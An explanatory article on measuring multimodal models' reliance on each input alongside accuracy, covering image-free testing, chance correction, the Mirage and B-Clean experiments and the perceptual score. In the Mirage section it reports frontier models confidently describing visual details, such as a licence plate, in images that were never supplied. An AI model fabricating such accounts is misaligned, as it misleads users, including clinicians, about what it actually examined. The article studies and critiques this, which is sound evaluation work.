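# Reporting how much a multimodal model relies on each input alongside its accuracy

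## What it means for a model to rely on an input

A multimodal model is a machine-learning system that takes in several kinds of data, called modalities, and turns them into one output. Modalities include images, text, sound recordings, video and tables of measurements. Researchers usually judge such a model by its accuracy, the share of test questions it gets right, but accuracy doesn't show which inputs the model used. For example, a model could score equally well on questions about photographs by using the photographs or the wording of the questions. *Perceptual Score* (Gat, Schwartz and Schwing, 2021), among other work, therefore proposes publishing a measure of reliance alongside accuracy. Reliance here means the degree to which a model's output depends on a given modality, and most of the difficulty lies in defining "depends".

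Visual question answering is the standard example. In the version defined in *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015), the model receives a photograph and a question in ordinary English and returns a short answer. The paper's best model used one network to turn the photograph into a list of numbers and another to do the same for the question. It multiplied the two lists element by element, used the result to score the thousand most common answers in the training data, and returned the highest-scoring one. Many newer systems cut the picture into patches and process the patches and words together. Both designs combine the image and text before producing an answer, so neither gives a separate answer for each input. Getting one requires a further experiment, as *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) points out for large pre-trained models.

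### Accuracy and what to compare it with

Accuracy is the share of test questions that a model answers correctly, under some rule for what counts as correct. For example, Agrawal and colleagues collected ten people's answers to each question and gave full marks to any answer that at least three of them had written.

An accuracy figure means little unless readers know what a model could score with less information. Chance level is the accuracy of blind guessing, which is one in four on a question with four options and, by the convention in *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026), zero on a question with a free-form answer. The majority-answer baseline always gives the most common answer in the data. For the *VQA* questions, that answer was "yes". *VQA* also tested a version that gave the most common answer to each type of question. A unimodal baseline is a separate model trained on only one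 modality, such as the questions without the photographs. *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?* (2020) recommends making these single-modality models as strong as possible, because a weak baseline makes a test seem to require both inputs when it may not.

Ablation, which is easily confused with a unimodal baseline, means removing or replacing one input of the model under study and observing the result. It gives evidence about the model itself, though the altered input may be unlike anything in the training data. The baseline is a different model trained without the photographs, so it gives evidence about how many of the test's questions can be answered from the wording alone.

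A text-only model can beat the majority answer because test questions contain shortcuts, which are regularities in the data that give the right answer without the reasoning the test's makers wanted to measure. In an example from *VQA*, "What color is the banana?", "yellow" is a good guess even without the image. Gat and colleagues describe biases that let a model "address the dataset" without addressing the task. Images contain shortcuts too, since the background of a photograph can give away the object in front of it. A model that uses the background this way relies heavily on the image but still doesn't do the intended reasoning.

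Where one modality offers strong enough shortcuts, training can end in unimodal collapse, in which the model accepts several modalities but in effect uses only one. *MM-SHAP* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2022) gives the example of a model that answers "How many…?" questions with "two", the most common answer in its training data. According to *MiMIC* (2026), collapse in current vision-language models often takes the form of text dominance, in which the model neglects visual cues. A shortcut in the data does not always lead to collapse, since a model may not use it. Opportunities for shortcuts are common, though, and *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models answer many benchmark questions correctly with no image at all.

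### One question, four outcomes

Take an imagined model and put the banana question to it four times, each time with the photograph and then again without.

| Photograph | Text | Right answer | Model's answer with the photograph | Model's answer without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A yellow banana | The question | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |
| A green banana | The question | Green | Green | Yellow |
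| A green banana in deep shade | The question | Green | Brown | Yellow |
| A green banana | The question and a caption, "a green banana" | Green | Green | Green |

The model answers correctly for the yellow banana, and would have done so without the image. It answers correctly for the plain green banana because of the image. For the shaded banana, the model used the image but misread the color, so its answer changed from "yellow" to "brown", which is wrong. For the captioned banana, either the photograph or the caption alone would have been enough to get the answer "green", if the model also answers "green" when given the photograph without the caption.

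Accuracy separates the shaded banana from the other three. Testing whether the answer changes when the photograph is removed instead groups the plain green banana with the shaded one, and the yellow banana with the captioned one. Neither measure separates the yellow banana from the captioned one, although they differ in a way most people would care about. The question alone gives no evidence about this particular banana, only a basis for a reasonable guess from bananas in general, whereas the caption states the fact.

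### Needed, enough, or influential

Saying that a model relies on the photograph can mean three things. The photograph may be needed, so that nobody could do better than guess without it. It may be enough, so that the photograph and the bare question determine the right answer. Or it may have changed this model's output on this example, for better or worse. All three hold for the plain green banana, which may be why the word "reliance" seems clear until one considers other cases. For the captioned banana, the photograph is enough but not needed. For the shaded banana, it changed the model's output to the wrong colour.

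*Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) traces the long-standing philosophical distinction between necessary and sufficient causes into the explanation of model outputs. The captioned banana is difficult to classify because the photograph and the caption would each have produced the answer "green" without the other. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) uses a helpful distinction between but-for causes and actual causes. An input is a but-for cause if changing it alone would have changed the outcome. By that standard, neither the photograph nor the caption caused the answer, which is hard to accept because the model got it from somewhere. An input is an actual cause under a weaker condition, that changing it changes the outcome for some setting of the other inputs. The photograph meets this condition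 because, with the caption blanked out, swapping the green banana for a yellow one changes the answer. It would not meet the condition in a model that ignores photographs altogether.

*Mirage*, by Asadi and colleagues, claims that a system whose outputs do not meaningfully change when the image is removed is, by definition, not grounding its reasoning in the image. This but-for definition fails when the text carries the same evidence as the image, because a model may use the image when it is present and the caption when it is not. The inference is much safer for the requests *Mirage* considers, such as describing and diagnosing a brain scan, because the text holds no evidence about the particular image.

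Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, turn these distinctions into a procedure. They run a model on each example with both inputs and then with each input alone, and note which single inputs reproduce the joint answer. If only one does, they treat that input as decisive. If each does, either sufficed, and if neither does, the model needed both. They compare the model's answers only with each other, not with the correct answer, so the procedure also works on the shaded banana. It is less reliable when few answers are possible. On a yes-or-no question, for example, a model that has lost one input will often match the joint answer by chance, and the procedure then wrongly credits the remaining input. Javadov and colleagues make claims only about the model's behaviour, not about the computation inside it. On the captioned banana, a model that processes both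 inputs every time would give the same answers as one that uses the photograph only when the caption is missing.

### Redundancy and synergy

The captioned banana is an example of redundancy, where either modality alone contains the needed information. The opposite is synergy, where the answer can be found only by combining modalities. An example is a photograph of a green banana on the left and a yellow one on the right, with the caption "Anna's banana is on the left". The photograph shows both colours, but the caption is needed to tell which banana is Anna's. The plain green banana is an example of uniqueness, where only one modality contains the answer.

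In *Multimodal Fusion Interactions*, Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) use human answers to apply these ideas to single examples. One person sees the first input, another sees the second, and a third sees both. Redundancy is the extent to which all of them give the same answer, uniqueness is the extent to which the answer depends on one input and not the other, and synergy is the extent to which the answer with both inputs differs from the answers with either alone. An example can have some of each, and in one version of the exercise people rate every component from zero to five. *Information-Theoretic Decomposition for Multimodal Interaction Learning* (2026) makes the same distinctions statistically, separating information about the correct answer that the modalities share, that only one of them has, or that emerges only from the two together.

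The labels depend on whether the question counts as one of the inputs. In the examples so far, the model always had the question, and only the caption and the photograph were treated as possible sources of the answer. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a Polish vision-language benchmark, includes a condition in which the model gets the image and any answer options but no question. If the question counts as the text modality, the photograph of the plain green banana is no longer enough, because without the question there is no way to know what to say about it. Almost every visual question that needs its image then becomes synergistic.

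### The question and the model, one example and the average

Whether a question requires the image is a property of the question, independent of any model. In *Read, Look or Listen?*, Madvil, Bitton and Schwartz (2023) test this with people. They give separate groups of workers multiple-choice questions about television scenes, along with the pictures alone, the subtitles alone or the sound alone. For example, only the workers who see the pictures can answer a question about the colour of the shirt a character wears during a conversation. After sorting the questions this way, Madvil and colleagues test a model on them, masking its inputs in turn.

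*VT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that pairs images with tables, has two measures for the same reason. One records how far a model's performance drops when an uninformative stand-in replaces a modality. The other compares the best image-only model with the best table-only model to estimate how informative each modality is in the dataset. Writing about explaining predictions more broadly, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither aim is correct in general and that the choice depends on the application. Reports on multimodal models would often benefit from both. A reliance figure is hard to judge without some knowledge of the questions, because low reliance on the image is a serious fault when the image is needed but no fault when the text answers the question.

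A sample-level reliance score describes a single example, and these scores can be averaged over a test set. If the average is split evenly between image and text, the model may have used both for every question, or it may have answered half the questions from the image alone and half from the text alone. The average may be enough for comparing two models, but someone deciding whether to act on a particular answer needs the sample-level score.

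### The choices inside every score

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) classifies 26 methods of explaining a model by how they remove an input, which behaviour of the model they examine, and how they summarise each input's influence. Scoring whole modalities also requires choosing what counts as a modality and how to scale and average the result. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) concludes that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method". That paper is about smaller units, such as pixels and words, but its conclusion also applies to modalities, which are large groups of those units.

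What counts as a modality depends on the definition. Parcalabescu, Trost and Frank (2021), in *What is Multimodality?*, point out that a definition by human senses makes printed text and pictures one modality, since people see both, while a definition by machine encoding makes two file formats of the same picture two modalities. They propose a definition based on the task, in which inputs differ in modality if they reach the learning system in different representations or consist of different basic kinds of information for that task. If a model reads the price off a shop sign in a photograph, it is unclear whether it has relied on the image or on text. *Hidden Forgetting in Continual Multimodal Learning* (2026) treats the image, the text recognised in it and any chart as separate channels, whereas a score with a single image modality would credit reliance on any of these to the image.

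A missing input can be left out entirely or replaced with a blank, an average, another example's data or a generated alternative, and each option has a different effect. For example, if a grey rectangle replaces the banana, the model may answer "grey", and a photograph from another test question may happen to show a banana.

Scores also differ in which change they measure. A score may count right answers that turn wrong, or any change of answer, or it may measure a shift in the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Suppose "yellow" is barely the most probable answer without the photograph of the yellow banana and nearly certain with it. The answer is the same either way, so only a score based on probabilities would register the large shift.

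Credit is hardest to divide when the inputs overlap or combine. For the captioned banana, either input is enough on its own, so removing them one at a time gives neither any credit, while supplying them one at a time gives each full credit. The Shapley value, an input's average added contribution over all orders in which the inputs could be added, splits the credit evenly. It would also split the credit evenly for Anna's banana if neither input alone moved the model towards "green".

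The last step is to scale and average the score, which can make it misleading even if the earlier choices were careful. If a score expresses reliance as percentage shares, a model that barely responds to either input can look identical to one that responds strongly to both. Dividing by the model's own accuracy can rank models differently from dividing by the room above the majority-answer baseline. If photographs correct a model's answers to some questions and spoil its answers to as many others, the average suggests no reliance when the score keeps plus and minus signs, and heavy reliance when it drops them.

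## What accuracy conceals: models tested without the image

The most direct way to find out whether a visual test needs its images is to withhold them and mark the answers as usual. The result is the model's image-free accuracy, the share of questions it answers correctly from the text alone. A high figure indicates a problem with the test. It is harder to tell whether it also indicates a problem with the model, and discussions of these experiments often conflate the two questions.

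### Answer habits and rebalanced datasets

Visual question answering models have been prone to answer habits from the start, such as answering "two" to every "How many…?" question. Goyal, Khot and colleagues tried to break such habits in *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2017) by pairing questions with a second, similar photograph that had a different answer. A model that used only the question would give the same answer for both photographs and get at least one wrong. A year later, in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues rearranged the data to create VQA-CP, in which the common answers in training differed from those in the test.

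Later benchmark makers used language models to filter questions. For MMMU-Pro, a set of questions from 30 academic subjects, they dropped those that text-only models could solve. This kind of filter removes only the questions that models of the time could solve without the image. Asadi and colleagues add that public benchmarks end up in the training data of the next generation of models, so each round of filtering is out of date by the time those models appear.

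### The *Mirage* experiments

In March 2026, Asadi and colleagues at Stanford University tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro twice on six benchmarks. Three of the benchmarks were general. These were MMMU-Pro and two sets of questions about videos, Video-MMMU and Video-MME. The other three covered radiology (VQA-RAD), microscopy (MicroVQA) and clinical cases (MedXpertQA-MM). For the second run, the researchers removed the images or video frames but kept the same prompts, which still told the models to answer from a picture.

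Asadi and colleagues divide the image-free accuracy by the ordinary accuracy and call the ratio the mirage score. A model that gets 80% right with images and 60% without has a mirage score of 75%. The models' average scores fell between 70 and 80%. Scores for the benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99%, with the medical ones towards the top. They also report that, for every model on every benchmark, image-free accuracy was larger than the accuracy the images added.

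The name comes from what the models wrote. In a separate test of 200 questions with no images, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini-3-Pro read a Texas licence plate, BYR 3342, off a photograph that didn't exist. A fluent description of an image is therefore no evidence that the model saw one, and checking the written reasoning won't catch what accuracy misses. (GPT-5.1 did worse when the researchers told it the image was missing and asked for a guess.)

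The prompts also named the benchmark, which probably matters. When Asadi and colleagues tested Gemini-3-Pro without images on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, its accuracy was higher if the prompt included the benchmark's name. The name carries no information about the missing image, so the model must have learned something about the typical patterns in these benchmarks.

### Correcting for chance

The mirage score is a ratio that counts lucky guesses as accuracy the model kept without its images.

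Asadi and colleagues give the number of questions that three of the models got right without images on three of the benchmarks, which makes a correction possible. They describe the MMMU-Pro questions as having four options and those in the other two benchmarks as having five, so chance is 25% and 20% respectively. All figures in the table are percentages or percentage points.

| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without images | Added by images | Without images, above chance |
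|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0 | 47.9 | 28.1 | 22.9 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 68.0 | 49.6 | 18.4 | 24.6 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro | 81.0 | 44.6 | 36.4 | 19.6 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5 | 43.9 | 21.6 | 23.9 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 65.9 | 49.2 | 16.7 | 29.2 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-3-Pro | 77.8 | 37.9 | 39.9 | 17.9 |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5 | 43.8 | 17.7 | 23.8 |
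| MicroVQA | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 63.5 | 44.9 | 18.6 | 24.9 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini-3-Pro | 68.8 | 32.1 | 36.7 | 12.1 |

Two of the nine pairs contradict the headline comparison even before any correction, because Gemini-3-Pro gained more from the images than it scored without them on both MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA. The counts may come from a different run than the published comparison, but "every pair" is too strong. After the correction, the images contribute more than the text in four of the nine pairs (all three for Gemini-3-Pro, and GPT-5.1 on MMMU-Pro), and the text contributes more in the other five. The general claim that the text contributes more therefore fails, most clearly for Gemini-3-Pro, the most accurate of the three models. The benchmarks are still flawed as tests of vision, because every model beats chance without the images, usually by 20 points or more, even on MMMU-Pro with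 its filter against text-only models.

Correcting for guessing also changes the ratio. Suppose a model works out a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest among four options, so that its accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. For GPT-5.1 on MMMU-Pro, an accuracy of 47.9% without images gives a *k* of 31%, and 76.0% with images gives 68%. The model's *k* without images is therefore 45% of its *k* with them, while its mirage score is 63%. The assumption is crude, because a model can sometimes rule out some options and guess among the others, but it is more accurate than counting every lucky guess as an answer the model worked out.

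How to interpret a text-only score depends heavily on the number of answer options. MMMU-Pro also exists in a version with up to ten options, where chance would be about 10%. If GPT-5.1's scores came from that version, its text-only score would be 37.9 points above chance, more than the 28.1 points added by images. The 430 VQA-RAD questions all have yes-or-no answers, so a model that scores 80% with images and guesses at random without them would have a mirage score of 62.5%. Asadi and colleagues attribute the high mirage scores of medical benchmarks to the difficulty of writing expert-level visual questions and to how much of medicine is statistical. Both explanations may be true, but the answer format alone could account for much of VQA-RAD's score.

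### Not needed or not used

When a model answers a question correctly without the image, and not by luck, it didn't need the image for that question. It may still have used the image when it had it. Asadi and colleagues state that they do not claim models never use images, but describing accuracy as a non-visual component plus a visual one encourages that reading. Subtracting accuracy without the image from accuracy with it credits the text with everything that either input could have supplied, so the photograph of the captioned banana would get no credit.

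The totals don't show how many questions the model got right both with and without the images. On MMMU-Pro's 1,730 questions, GPT-5.1 got 829 right without images and about 1,315 right with them. Anywhere from 414 to 829 questions could be in both groups. If all 829 are, adding the images corrected 486 wrong answers and made no right answer wrong. If only 414 are, adding the images corrected all 901 wrong answers but made half of the right ones wrong. Neither extreme is likely, but both give the same mirage score.

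The gain from adding the images sets a minimum for how often they mattered. For the total to rise by 486, at least 486 answers must have gone from wrong to right, so the images made a difference on at least 28% of the questions. (Answers also vary from run to run, but that variation should roughly cancel out in the total.) Image-free accuracy doesn't set a maximum, because a model can use every image and still be able to answer many of the questions without them.

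### A text-only model that beat radiologists

ReXVQA is a benchmark of about 696,000 four-option questions on 160,000 chest X-ray studies. In *Mirage*, Asadi and colleagues took Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a text-only language model with about 3 billion parameters, and trained it further on 100,000 questions and answers from the benchmark's public training set, without the X-rays. On held-out test questions, it outscored every frontier multimodal model in the comparison and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. Some of the explanations it wrote were indistinguishable from the reference ones.

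The base model came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test. During the extra training, it must have learned how the questions are phrased, which findings are common, and what wrong options tend to look like. The held-out questions come from the same benchmark and presumably share these regularities. This unusually strong unimodal baseline shows that a model can score highly on ReXVQA without reading X-rays, which seriously weakens the score as evidence of a model's skill.

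The result is weak evidence about other models, since it doesn't show whether Gemini-3-Pro, for example, learned to exploit the same cues. The radiologists had presumably not studied 100,000 of the benchmark's questions with their answers, as the model had, so the comparison tested skill at predicting the question-writers more than skill in radiology. The result is better evidence about explanations. If a model with no access to images can write a convincing account of an X-ray, a convincing account from a multimodal model is not evidence that it used the image.

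### B-Clean and the cost of luck

Asadi and colleagues propose to repair existing benchmarks with a filter called B-Clean. They run each model under comparison without images and delete every question that at least one of them gets right. They then compare the models, with images, on the remaining questions. An optional step, which they skipped, also deletes the questions that a specially trained text-only model can answer.

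For GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro, the filter removed about three-quarters of each benchmark, leaving 428 of 1,730 questions in MMMU-Pro, 514 of 2,000 in MedXpertQA-MM and 240 of 1,042 in MicroVQA. Lucky guesses account for much of this, so fewer than three-quarters of the questions were answerable from the text. If a four-option question can't be answered without the picture, the chance that three models guessing independently all miss it is 0.75³, or 42%. The filter therefore deletes 58% of such questions, and with ten models it would delete 94%.

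B-Clean removed 75% of MMMU-Pro. If lucky guesses led it to remove 58% of the questions that can't be answered from the text, then only about 41% of the benchmark has to be answerable from the text to explain that total. Models that share training data probably make similar guesses, which would mean fewer lucky deletions and a higher share, so 41% is nearer a lower bound than an estimate. Lucky deletions don't bias the comparison much, because they remove visual questions more or less at random, but they waste questions and make the removal rate useless as a measure of contamination. Asking each question several times with the options shuffled would help separate the answers a model can work out from the ones it guesses.

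Scores on the remaining questions are also hard to interpret. On the cleaned MicroVQA, the three models scored 15.4, 22.1 and 23.2% with the images, while guessing among five options gives 20%. Deleting every question that any model can answer from the text also deletes the easier questions, and those that remain may be too hard for these models or may include some with faulty answer keys. Accuracy would then fall even for models that use every image. However, Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 68.0% on the whole of MMMU-Pro and 68.2% on the cleaned part, whereas one would expect a lower score on the cleaned part if the deleted questions were the easy, text-solvable ones.

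Asadi and colleagues stress that the filtered scores are relative and hold only for the models that took part in the cleaning. They put more weight on the rankings, which changed on two of the three benchmarks. GPT-5.1 fell from second to third on MMMU-Pro and rose from third to second on MedXpertQA-MM. Gemini-3-Pro came first on all three benchmarks before and after. The new orderings depend on very few questions. GPT-5.1 trails Gemini-2.5-Pro by about five questions on the cleaned MMMU-Pro and leads it by about ten on the cleaned MedXpertQA-MM. I am not confident that either ordering would hold in a second run. The loss of GPT-5.1's eight-point lead over Gemini-2.5-Pro on MMMU-Pro is a more solid finding, because a nine-point swing is harder to attribute to noise. A buyer choosing between the two models on their published scores would want to know about it.

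### Larger losses on other benchmarks

Other tests from 2026 show models losing a larger share of their accuracy without images. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science Edge Evaluation*, gave 28 models 1,116 questions about laboratory results. Experts in chemistry, biology and materials science wrote the questions around spectra, gels, microscope pictures and similar evidence, and the team removed or rewrote any it found answerable from the text alone. Removing the images cut the models' combined correct answers from 11,102 to 6,570 out of 31,248, a drop of 14.5 percentage points that left them with 59% of their original accuracy. For ten of the models, the runs with and without images also differed in small ways, such as how the options were formatted. Han and colleagues separately report results for six models whose inputs matched. These models lost 16.8 points on average, so the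 mismatch doesn't seem to explain the drop.

The 28 models include some of the newest. The table shows how much the loss varies among a selection of them. One reason it varies is that some models more often point out that the image is missing and decline to answer. The last column gives the share of text-only runs in which this happened.

| Model | With images | Without images | Share of accuracy kept | Answer withheld |
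|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 54.9% | 31.4% | 57% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.7% | 19.9% | 37% | 48.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 53.2% | 19.2% | 36% | 48.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 44.2% | 24.5% | 55% | 8.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 37.0% | 12.8% | 35% | 51.2% |
| Intern-S1 Pro | 16.3% | 15.6% | 96% | 0.5% |

The three models that kept the least accuracy are the three that declined to answer about half the time. Han and colleagues count a withheld answer as wrong, so a model that sensibly declines when the image is missing looks more dependent on images than one that guesses. GPT-6 Astra was right on about 38% of the questions it answered, a higher rate than Gemini 4 Argon's over the whole set. That comparison isn't fair either, because Astra presumably declined the questions where the text helped least. Still, the gap between the shares of accuracy that Astra and Argon kept, 37% and 57%, can't be read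 as a difference in how much the two models use images.

Intern-S1 Pro shows a different weakness of the ratio. It keeps 96% of its accuracy without the image, so it may be an extreme case of a model that ignores pictures. But because its accuracy with the image is only 16.3%, it may equally be a model that looks at every spectrum and misreads it.

Lee, Son and colleagues (2026), in *KMMMU*, ran the same check on a benchmark built from Korean examinations. Without images, Gemini-3-Flash fell from 45.15% to 20.43% and GPT-5-Mini from 21.32% to 9.75%, so each kept about 45% of its accuracy. The way the benchmark was built strongly affects these seemingly reassuring figures. Lee and colleagues started with some 68,000 questions and discarded every one that any of four multimodal models could answer, which left 3,466. The scores with images match those on a still harder subset of 627 questions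 that three further models had all got wrong. Such severe filtering removes easy questions of every kind, including those with easy textual cues. It can also leave behind questions whose most tempting answer is wrong, which may be why GPT-5-Mini's text-only score is so low for a mostly multiple-choice benchmark.

The most useful part of the exercise is Lee and colleagues' manual check of the 60 questions that GPT-5-Mini had answered correctly from the text. In some, the wording already gave most of the decisive conditions and the picture was supplementary. In others, the model could have relied on general knowledge of the subject, eliminated options, or recognised a standard type of diagram from the form of the answers. Some science problems stated everything needed for the calculation in symbols. Image-free accuracy doesn't distinguish between problems that the text fully specifies and problems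 whose options give the answer away. A model that solves a physics problem fully specified in words has done nothing wrong, but the problem shouldn't count as a test of vision. If the options give the answer away, a correct answer doesn't show that the model can do the physics either.

With more than two modalities, removing one at a time can badly understate how much the inputs matter. Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Modality Fault Lines*, tested 14 models on 273 questions that come with text, sound and either video or a still picture. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 84.15% with all inputs, 70.98% without the visuals and 78.49% without the sound, losses of about 13 and 6 points. With the text alone it scored 40.77%, a loss of 43 points, which is more than twice the sum of the separate losses. The most likely reason is that the visuals and the sound carry some of the same information. With only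 the question and the answer options, the model scored 34.48%. Averaged over the 14 models, accuracy was 74% with all inputs, 61% without the visuals and 32% with only the question and options.

Kang and colleagues nonetheless argue that removing a modality altogether changes the task, and mixes up a model's reliance on the input with its reaction to an unfamiliar situation. I think the objection is right but applies mainly to low scores. An unfamiliar input might make a model do worse than the text allows, but it is hard to see how it would produce correct answers that the text doesn't support. High accuracy without the image, once corrected for chance, is therefore good evidence that a model can pass the benchmark from the text alone. Low accuracy is more ambiguous, because the text may not have contained the answer, the missing image may have made the model perform worse, or the model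 may have declined to guess without it.

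## Scoring reliance by the fall in accuracy: the perceptual score

Gat and colleagues introduced the perceptual score in 2021. It measures a model's reliance on images by replacing them instead of withholding them. They test a trained model, shuffle the images among the test questions, test it again, and use the fall in accuracy as the score. They measure reliance on the questions, or on any other modality, by shuffling that input instead. They preferred shuffling to other ways of removing an input because it has no settings to tune, though it can produce odd pairs, such as a question about a banana with an image of a bus.

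### The score for one example

For a single test example, the score is

sample-level score = accuracy with all inputs − accuracy with one modality exchanged

The first term is 1 if the model's original answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second is the share of right answers when the example's input in the modality under study is swapped for that of randomly drawn test examples and its other inputs stay the same. Gat and colleagues make five such swaps for each example.

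Suppose the model from the banana examples is given the photograph of the plain green banana and answers "green". With five exchanged photographs, it answers "yellow" four times and "green" once, for a photograph of a lawn. Its accuracy falls from 1 to 0.2, so the image score is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. For the yellow banana, the model answers "yellow" whatever the photograph shows, so its accuracy stays at 1 and the score is 1 − 1 = 0.

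When the original answer is wrong, the first term is 0 and the score can't be positive. For example, the model called the shaded green banana "brown". If one of the five exchanged photographs makes it say "green", the score is −0.2, and if none does, the score is 0. Gat and colleagues interpret a negative score to mean that the modality "irritates" the model. A score of 0 is harder to interpret, because the shaded and yellow bananas can both get it even though only the shaded banana's photograph changed the model's answer. Parcalabescu and Frank built MM-SHAP partly in response to this problem.

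### The average over a test set

The overall score starts from the average of the sample-level scores, which equals the model's ordinary accuracy minus its accuracy after the exchange. If *A* is the ordinary accuracy, *s* the average chance that an exchanged photograph makes a right answer wrong, and *r* the average chance that it makes a wrong answer right, the fall in accuracy is *A* × *s* − (1 − *A*) × *r*.

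Gat and colleagues tested LXMERT, a 2019 model pre-trained on large numbers of image–text pairs, on VQAv2, a dataset in which Goyal and colleagues had paired each question with two similar photographs. Exchanging the photographs lowered LXMERT's accuracy from 68.97% to 36.46%, a fall of 32.51 percentage points. If the exchange corrected no wrong answers, it made about 47% of the right answers wrong. If it corrected one wrong answer in ten, that share rises to about 52%. The fall is therefore again only a minimum for the share of all answers that went from right to wrong.

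LXMERT's remaining accuracy of 36.46% doesn't estimate how well it could answer from the question alone, because a wrong photograph can lead the model to a wrong answer in a way that a missing one can't. Scores from exchanged images therefore shouldn't be ranked alongside accuracies measured without images.

Gat and colleagues repeat the calculation five times with new partners and report the mean and standard deviation. For LXMERT's image score, the standard deviation is about 0.4 points. This reflects only the random choice of partners, and retraining the model or using new questions could shift the score by more.

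### Two ways to scale the fall

A fall of 32.51 points means more on a test where always giving the most common answer already scores well. Task-normalisation therefore divides the fall by one minus the accuracy of that strategy, which is the most any model could improve on it. On VQAv2 the most common answer is right 31.42% of the time, so LXMERT's score is 32.51 / 68.58, or 47.4%. Model-normalisation divides by the model's own accuracy instead, which gives 32.51 / 68.97, or 47.1%.

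The two results are close only because LXMERT's accuracy is close to 68.58%. LMH, a 2019 method built to discourage models from exploiting superficial patterns in questions, has an accuracy of 54.33% on the same data and loses 26.43 points. Its task-normalised image score of 38.5% is the lowest of the four models tested, but its model-normalised score of 48.6% is the highest. Gat and colleagues recommend using both scores. The task-normalised score increases with a model's skill at the task as well as its use of the image, and model-normalisation is meant to remove the effect of skill.

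Model-normalisation has the same weakness as the mirage score, because it counts lucky guesses as accuracy the model kept. When the photographs were exchanged, LXMERT lost 24% of its accuracy on yes-or-no questions and 72% on questions that ask for neither a yes or no nor a number. Random guesses are right about half the time on yes-or-no questions, so even a perfect model that depended entirely on the photograph would lose only about 50% of its accuracy. The 24% therefore doesn't show that LXMERT mostly ignores photographs on these questions. Task-normalisation makes the gap much smaller, with scores of 41% on yes-or-no questions and 46% on the other group.

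An experiment with artificial data in the *Appendix* to *Perceptual Score* (2021) illustrates this ceiling. The data had three modalities, *a*, *b* and *c*. The right answer depended on whether the product of a number in *a* and a number in *b* was positive, and *c* contributed more as its variance increased. (The printed rule omits *c*, but *c* must have affected the answer, because a linear model reached 82% accuracy largely by using it.) With the variance of *c* at zero, a small neural network answered everything correctly, and exchanging either *a* or *b* cut its accuracy by about 50 points. Its model-normalised scores for *a* and *b* were therefore 50%, even though it depended completely on both.

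In the rest of the experiment, the score behaved as a measure of reliance should. The score for *c* started at zero and rose to about 33 points as *c* became more informative. A linear model can't multiply *a* by *b*, and its scores for both stayed near zero. However, *a* and *b* each accounted for a loss of 50 points when the network was only 50 points above chance, so the falls for separate modalities can't be read as shares of performance.

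### Tracing the gain of CSS

The score was most useful for finding suspicious results. In 2020 the most accurate method on VQA-CP, the dataset with rearranged answer frequencies, was CSS. It builds on LMH by adding training examples in which important objects in the photograph or words in the question are masked and the correct answer is changed. *Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Chen, 2020) argues that the extra examples force models to focus on all the critical objects and words, and reports a record accuracy of 58.95%, 6.5 points above LMH.

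In Gat and colleagues' own run, CSS answered 83.11% of the yes-or-no questions correctly with the right photographs and 82.52% with randomly swapped ones, a fall of 0.59 points. LMH's accuracy fell by 13.27 points.

Gat and colleagues used the sample-level scores to find the questions behind this result, and many of them began with "do", "has", "can" or "is a". In the original training data, the answer to every question beginning with "has" was "no". In the test data, the answer was "yes" 88% of the time according to the paper's text, but always "yes" according to its table. The extra CSS examples doubled the number of these questions in training and split their answers evenly between "yes" and "no". CSS then answered "yes" to all of them in the test, while LMH did so 47% of the time. An even split doesn't by itself explain why a model would always answer "yes", and Gat and colleagues don't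 say why it did.

The researchers tested whether the change in answer frequencies was enough to explain the gain in accuracy. They trained LMH on the CSS examples but left the photographs and questions unmasked, and it scored 57.54%, compared with 52.23% for ordinary LMH and 57.89% for CSS. About 94% of CSS's gain over ordinary LMH therefore appeared without the masking that was supposed to produce it. This is much stronger evidence than the perceptual score alone, because the researchers manipulated the suspected cause directly.

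The majority-answer accuracies fit the same explanation. The more common yes-or-no answer in the original training set is right for 35.5% of the test's yes-or-no questions, and the more common one in the CSS training set is right for 64.5%. These figures add up to 100%, as they would if the extra examples had reversed which answer was more common.

### Social videos, dialogue and crowds

SocialIQ is a test of social understanding in which a model gets a video, a question and a proposed answer, and judges whether the answer is correct. Gat and colleagues' best model scored 67.38%, compared with 57.14% for always giving the most common answer. Exchanging the videos lowered the model's accuracy by 2.96 points, and exchanging the questions lowered it by 2.19. Exchanging the proposed answers lowered it by 10.27 points, to the level of always giving the most common answer.

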